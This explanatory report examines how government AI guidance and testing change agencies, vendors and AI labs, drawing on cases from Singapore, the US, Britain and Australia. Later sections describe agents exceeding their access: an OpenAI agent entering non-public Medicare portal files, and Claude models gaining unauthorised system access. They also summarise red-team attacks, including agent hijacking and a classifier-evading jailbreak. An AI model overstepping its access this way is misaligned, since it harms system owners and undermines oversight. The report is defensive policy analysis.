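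American agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 20 agencies with the requirements and reported in December 2023 that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data. This outside check is stronger evidence than a simple count of the roughly 1,200 current and planned uses the agencies listed. In July 2025 the office found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in one year. Some of that increase could reflect better reporting, but agencies were clearly acquiring many more systems that needed testing.

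Both reports predate the April 2026 deadline for agencies to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact systems, so they can't show whether agencies met it. Waivers will also be hard to interpret, because an agency with none may have tested every high-impact system properly or may have classified very few systems as high-impact. To find out which, an auditor would need to sample the systems the agency classed as low-risk and check what they do.

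### Shared platforms

Governments can also provide AI through shared platforms instead of relying on each team to read and follow the guidance. In Singapore, agencies can use PlatformAI to get models with Sentinel's filters already in place. In the United States, GSA launched USAi in August 2025 to let federal staff use and compare models from several labs. Australia has GovAI, a shared government service for trying out and using AI. These platforms differ in what they provide, and an application that uses an approved model may still be untested.

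Safe defaults could stop many more harmful messages. Suppose 100 agencies run chatbots with equal traffic, and 40 of them install a filter that catches 80% of harmful messages. Across all the chatbots, the filter catches 32%. If a platform gave all 100 agencies the same filter, it would catch 80%. But all the chatbots would then miss the same messages, so an attacker who found one gap could use it everywhere.

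Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect for any of the platforms. A government could measure it fairly easily by moving applications to the platform in batches. Testers would send the same unseen prompts to the applications that had moved and to those still waiting, then compare how often each group gave harmful answers and refused legitimate questions. Counting the agencies that have joined a platform would not measure the effect, because teams may turn the filters off or set the cut-offs so high that the filters do little.

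Some governments are going further and building one chatbot for everybody. America.gov, which opened in September 2026 with Google as a technology partner, answers questions about benefits, fees and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the chatbot will only give information until 2027, when the government plans to add applications and renewals. With a single chatbot, one expert team can do the testing that dozens of agencies might have skipped. That team still needs tax officials to point out that a gift of a house can be taxable, and health officials to report that an income ceiling has changed.

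## Whether vendors and AI labs change what they do

Suppose a software firm sells the financing chatbot to several governments and says in its brochure that the product follows IMDA's Starter Kit. The firm may have spent months fixing faults it found with the kit's tests, or it may have added the claim without changing the product.

### What would count as influence

The evidence that guidance affects a company can be weak or strong:

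| What the company does | Example with the chatbot | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a document | It names the Starter Kit in its brochure | Whether anyone there used it |
| Joins a government test | It lets outside testers question the chatbot | Whether it acted on the results |
| Changes a product | It adds a filter for advice to skip dialysis | Whether it would have done so anyway |
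| Makes a change it would not otherwise have made | It adds the filter only because the test exposed the gap | How much harm the filter prevents |

The guidance's influence on what companies do is the hardest kind to show, because nobody can observe the same company operating without the guidance. The best evidence is usually a specific fault that a government test found and the company then fixed. Comparing companies that join tests with companies that don't is less useful, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

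Vendors that cite guidance are easy to find. Unique, which sells AI software to financial firms, compared its own practices with a handbook from Singapore's banks and concluded in *A practical guide to AI risk management in finance* that its approach "holds up". Unique assessed itself and found nothing to change, though having a shared document may still help it answer a bank's questions.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

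In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, Singapore's main attempt to involve companies directly. It brought together 17 organisations that had LLM applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations found their own tester, and the foundation matched the rest. The tester had to be independent of whoever built or ran the application and test the whole application, not just the model.

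About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Twelve applications were for staff and five for customers or the public. Sixteen were in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Most participants ran their applications themselves, but five were vendors that planned to supply theirs to business clients.

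Each organisation chose the risks it cared about, most often inaccuracy. Public benchmarks rarely met their needs, and participants in 13 of the 17 cases struggled to find or create suitable test data. LLM judges graded answers in 14 cases, and people reviewed answers in 13. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

The testing firm SoftServe used component testing on a Changi General Hospital tool that reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with a human expert's version, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's fixed decision tree to see which recommendation they led to. Both tests ran as ordinary scripts, so neither depended on an LLM judge.

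The pilot clearly influenced the government, since IMDA describes it as a rich source of insights for the Starter Kit. Its effect on the companies is harder to establish. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results", so they can't say how many applications failed or how many companies fixed what the testers found. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit participants, some of whom worried about revealing how their systems worked. But the foundation could have asked each pair for anonymous counts of serious failures before and after the company made changes.

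The pilot has since become a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 the two together had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists three organisations in both years: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude. Each used a different tester the second time. Testing takes staff time, so their return is better evidence that they found it useful than a testimonial. Fourtitude's 2026 case concerns custom guardrails for the Asia-Pacific region, a year after its customer service chatbot was tested for content that could offend Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities. The earlier test may have led to the guardrails, but the compendium doesn't say so.

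The benefit is clearer for testing firms, because the government is helping to create a market for their work. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit them, and six firms had already shown interest. Buyers can use accreditation to identify a competent tester, but it doesn't oblige them to fix the problems the tester finds.

IMDA could measure the sandbox's effect on companies if more applied than it could take. It could admit 30 of 60 applicants at random, then six months later have testers put the same unseen questions to all 60 companies' LLM applications. Because admission would be random, any large difference between the two groups would probably be due to the sandbox.

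### The airport chatbot

The most detailed public case from the pilot is AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Singapore's Changi Airport. It is built much like the financing chatbot. Two firms tested it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax*.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, tested for harmful content in six categories, including hate, illegal activity and misinformation campaigns. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of the chatbot and adapted them to the replies. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and scores of 3 or more counted as failures. The airport group and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on this part, and the chatbot's developer needed roughly another week to connect the two systems. Partway through, PRISM Eval upgraded its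 platform, and the team had to adjust its scripts before it could finish.

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get an undesirable answer. An average can hide the easiest route, which an attacker will want to use. If nine kinds of harmful answer take 100 steps each and a tenth kind takes two steps, the average is still about 90. The airport also had no accepted standard for how many steps were enough. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with plain LLMs, but these lack the filters and documents of a finished chatbot, so the airport relied mainly on its own expectations of quality.

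Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, tested how the airport's chatbot responded to ordinary travellers. It generated about 100 conversations for each topic and checked them for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. One automated judge split each answer into claims and compared them with the airport's documents. The testers refined the automated judges three or four times until the verdicts matched what the airport wanted, and people then reviewed a sample from every topic.

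The airport probably made changes after the testing, but none of the published accounts lists them or gives a score from before or after. Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport group, says in Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) that the simulations identified "previously overlooked or under tested cases" and that the risk report highlighted areas for improvement. PRISM Eval's plan also included a phase for improvements between a baseline test and a follow-up test. Guardrails AI had a commercial reason to publish a satisfied customer's remarks.

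### A start-up in Meta's incubator

According to EDB's *Meta boosts AI innovation in Singapore with Llama Demo Day*, 40 organisations received six months of mentoring in an incubator that Meta ran in Singapore for products based on its Llama models. Their training covered both Meta's own protection tools and IMDA's Starter Kit. One participant, the start-up CREX, is building a platform that turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into reports on their carbon emissions.

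CREX used the kit to identify what could go wrong: the model might invent an emissions figure, a hotel might try to make it report zero emissions, or one customer might see another's data. According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, the company then based the model's answers on a verified database of emission factors, had people check outputs and tested repeatedly against expected results. CREX says it had not approached risks systematically before the programme.

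This is better evidence of influence than a citation or inclusion in a test, because the company describes both what it changed and how it worked before. However, the kit came with mentors, Meta's tools and the chance of a US$30,000 prize, so the kit's contribution is unclear. CREX might have added a verified database anyway, since auditors would probably not accept emissions figures without one.

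It is also unclear how much safer the product became. CREX had not started formally tracking hallucinations, so its "significant qualitative improvements" can't be checked. IMDA also reports that some features took 18 hours to develop instead of 18 months. Better safety testing is very unlikely to explain a speedup of about 730 times.

CREX planned to adopt filters from Amazon and Meta by the end of 2025, and to build its own filters for factual errors because existing tools did not handle them well. GovTech's playbook does not cover factual errors well either.

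### The banks' handbook

Singapore's banks wrote guidance for themselves. A working group of ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, produced the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), with support from the consultancy Accenture and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks. The current edition has May 2025 on its cover, but the association published it on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026).

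The banks use "guardrail" much more broadly than GovTech does. Their nine are:

- governance and training across the whole organisation
- filtering and control
- customised model design, such as fine-tuning
- red teaming
- prompt design
- monitoring and validation
- human review
- user feedback
- transparency and consent

A bank picks from these according to risk. A tool that summarises internal documents may need only a few, while one that helps decide who gets a loan may need most of them. The handbook is firmer about cost than most government guidance, saying that a bank should not run an application it can't afford to run responsibly.

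Some of the technical advice is weaker. For summaries, the handbook recommends setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a model that misreads a contract may misread it the same way every time. The handbook also suggests measuring how similar a summary is to its source, but such a measure, like the BLEU metric in Australia's standard, can miss a single wrong figure.

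The working group based the handbook on more than thirty uses of AI in its members' organisations. The member banks may therefore have changed little, and a smaller bank without such experience has more to gain from the handbook. The association also planned to add the guardrails to Project Moonshot, IMDA's testing toolkit, so the banks' practice could shape a government tool.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the banks, may have more effect than the handbook. It issued guidelines on AI risk management in October 2026, and the banks have written a companion guide on how to check that their controls work, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *AI & Data Management*. A bank can ignore its trade association more easily than MAS, and if it has to satisfy MAS, it will ask its software vendors for evidence.

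### What governments borrow from vendors

Much of the technical content in Singapore's guidance comes from the companies it might be expected to influence:

| Supplier | Filters that GovTech mentions | Benchmarks that IMDA lists |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | PromptGuard | CyberSecEval 4, for prompt injection |
| Microsoft | Presidio and Azure AI Content Safety | BIPIA, for instructions hidden in documents |
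| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | – |
| Lakera, a security company | – | PINT, for prompt injection |
| MLCommons | – | AILuminate, for harmful content, with a jailbreak version in development in January 2026 |

A small government team can't build every filter itself, and large companies see far more attacks than one agency does, so using their services makes sense. GovTech presents these outside services as examples and warns developers that using them means sending data to a third party.

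It is risky for one organisation to supply both the safeguard and the test, as GovTech does with LionGuard and RabakBench. A start-up that protects its product with Meta's PromptGuard and measures the result with Meta's CyberSecEval could get a good score even if Meta had overlooked the same kind of attack in both. An agency can reduce this risk by taking the filter and the benchmark from different organisations and writing some of its own test questions. IMDA describes the prompt injection benchmarks as reference points that developers may need to adapt to test their own applications.

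Labs are also helping to write future assessments. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical ways of assessing AI. Labs know things about their models that no outsider does, but a company that helps decide what a test measures can steer it, deliberately or not, towards what its products already do well.

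### Labs and the digital agencies

Google has gone furthest in working with a digital agency. In August 2025 it began testing agents that operate a computer much as a person would, together with GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The trial lasted about four months, and one of its three uses was automated quality testing for government (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *AI Agents*). The partners published the findings on 20 May 2026 (summarised in Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*, 2026) and intended them to inform how companies develop agents as well as how governments use them. Google's participation shows that it was interested in the results, but not that it changed a model because of them.

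No safety framework or system card from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to cite GovTech's playbook, the Starter Kit, Britain's AI Playbook or Australia's technical standard. A safety framework sets out how a lab will manage severe risks, and a system card describes the tests on a particular model. These documents are long and change often, so one could contain a passing reference. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the British and American security institutes and METR as outside evaluators, but no digital agency.

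The digital agencies write for people who build applications, while the labs' frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons, so a lab could follow the agencies' guidance without mentioning it in its framework. A lab could also change a product because government customers requested it in their contracts, without citing the guidance that prompted the request. Still, there is very little evidence that the agencies' documents have changed how labs train their models.

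### Labs and the security institutes

There is much better evidence that the security institutes have changed what labs do. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described safeguards they had changed after tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. It first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

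In May 2025 the British institute began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed the product in some cases, changed how it enforced its rules in others, and trained some of its classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI prepared ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for release, so the institute could test each new version of the defences.

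Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that block attempts to get around Claude's limits. The testers found an attack that worked across many harmful requests and avoided detection. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness rather than blocking only that attack.

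In each of these cases, a government team found a specific fault and the company then fixed it. Someone else might have found the same faults later, since OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards and Anthropic pays outside researchers who report flaws. But those efforts had not yet dealt with these faults, so the institutes at least caused the labs to fix them sooner.

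The evidence comes mostly from the labs. NIST refers to concrete security improvements that followed from CAISI's work, and the AI Security Institute writes that its experts help developers strengthen their systems, but both direct readers to the companies' own accounts. Neither lab published full results from before and after the changes. The companies also had a reason to describe the partnership favourably, although admitting to a serious flaw could make their products look worse.

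The labs gave the institutes access that the digital agencies didn't have, including unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed and information about how the defences worked. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. An ordinary attacker would have none of this, and OpenAI says some of the faults would have been much harder to find from outside. A deployer that rents a model also lacks this access, so it can report that the financing chatbot gave dangerous advice but can't tell the lab which part of the model's defences failed.

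Few of these improvements would directly help the financing chatbot. Better protection against biological misuse, for example, would not stop it from giving the wrong income ceiling. The fix to ChatGPT Agent is closer to what a digital agency needs, because an attacker could also hijack an agent that files subsidy claims.

### The Medicare breach

The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government system in June 2026 was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It accessed public and non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). A filter on requests would probably not have helped, because research into health statistics is an ordinary request.

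Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how slowly the company had disclosed it. He said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra too, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

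The government announced its planned AI regulator within two months of the breach becoming public, and the proposed duty to report cybersecurity incidents closely matches what went wrong. OpenAI also disclosed more, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures give outsiders more to examine, but they don't show that future agents will stay within their limits.

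Anthropic reported similar trouble on 30 July, when it said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It has since described changes to its alignment and security work. Both companies visibly responded to public failures within months.

Canada's principle of bounded autonomy directly addresses this kind of failure, but Canada's guide is for federal departments. Neither that guide nor Australia's addendum on agents requires a lab to restrict its own agents.

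### Laws, customers and lawsuits

Labs also have legal reasons to change. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

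OpenAI and Anthropic reported their fixes in September 2025, before any of the three state laws had taken effect, so those laws can't have required the fixes. The companies may have been preparing for regulation they expected, and the European duties had just begun. But OpenAI learned of two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent from CAISI's testers, and a general duty to manage risk would not have revealed them.

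By contrast, state laws give labs a legal reason to publish frameworks and report incidents in 2026, so a government playbook isn't needed to explain why they do. But those laws have gaps that matter abroad. Even if an incident like the Medicare breach met California's definition of a serious one, the report would go to California authorities, not to the Australian government.

OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the expertise and access this requires, and calls for a stronger CAISI. The argument is reasonable, given what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. One national system would also be more convenient for OpenAI than several state ones, so its support reflects more than good experiences with government testers.

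Customers probably have the most influence on the vendors between the labs and the public. A bank that must satisfy MAS can refuse to buy software without test results, and a hotel's auditors can reject an emissions figure that CREX cannot trace. Guidance can help such customers decide what to ask for, even if the vendor never reads it. Lawsuits can also put pressure on companies. After a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, any company with a customer service chatbot had a financial reason to check the chatbot's answers.

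These pressures often arrive together. Suppose the vendor of the financing chatbot adds a filter for medical advice in the same month that a hospital demands one, a rival is sued and IMDA publishes a new edition of its kit. The vendor may publicly credit the kit because that looks better than admitting it feared a lawsuit. Its internal records would be more reliable evidence of why it added the filter, particularly if they link the filter to a failed test. The developers of GOV.UK Chat recorded such a link when they explained why they had added their filter.
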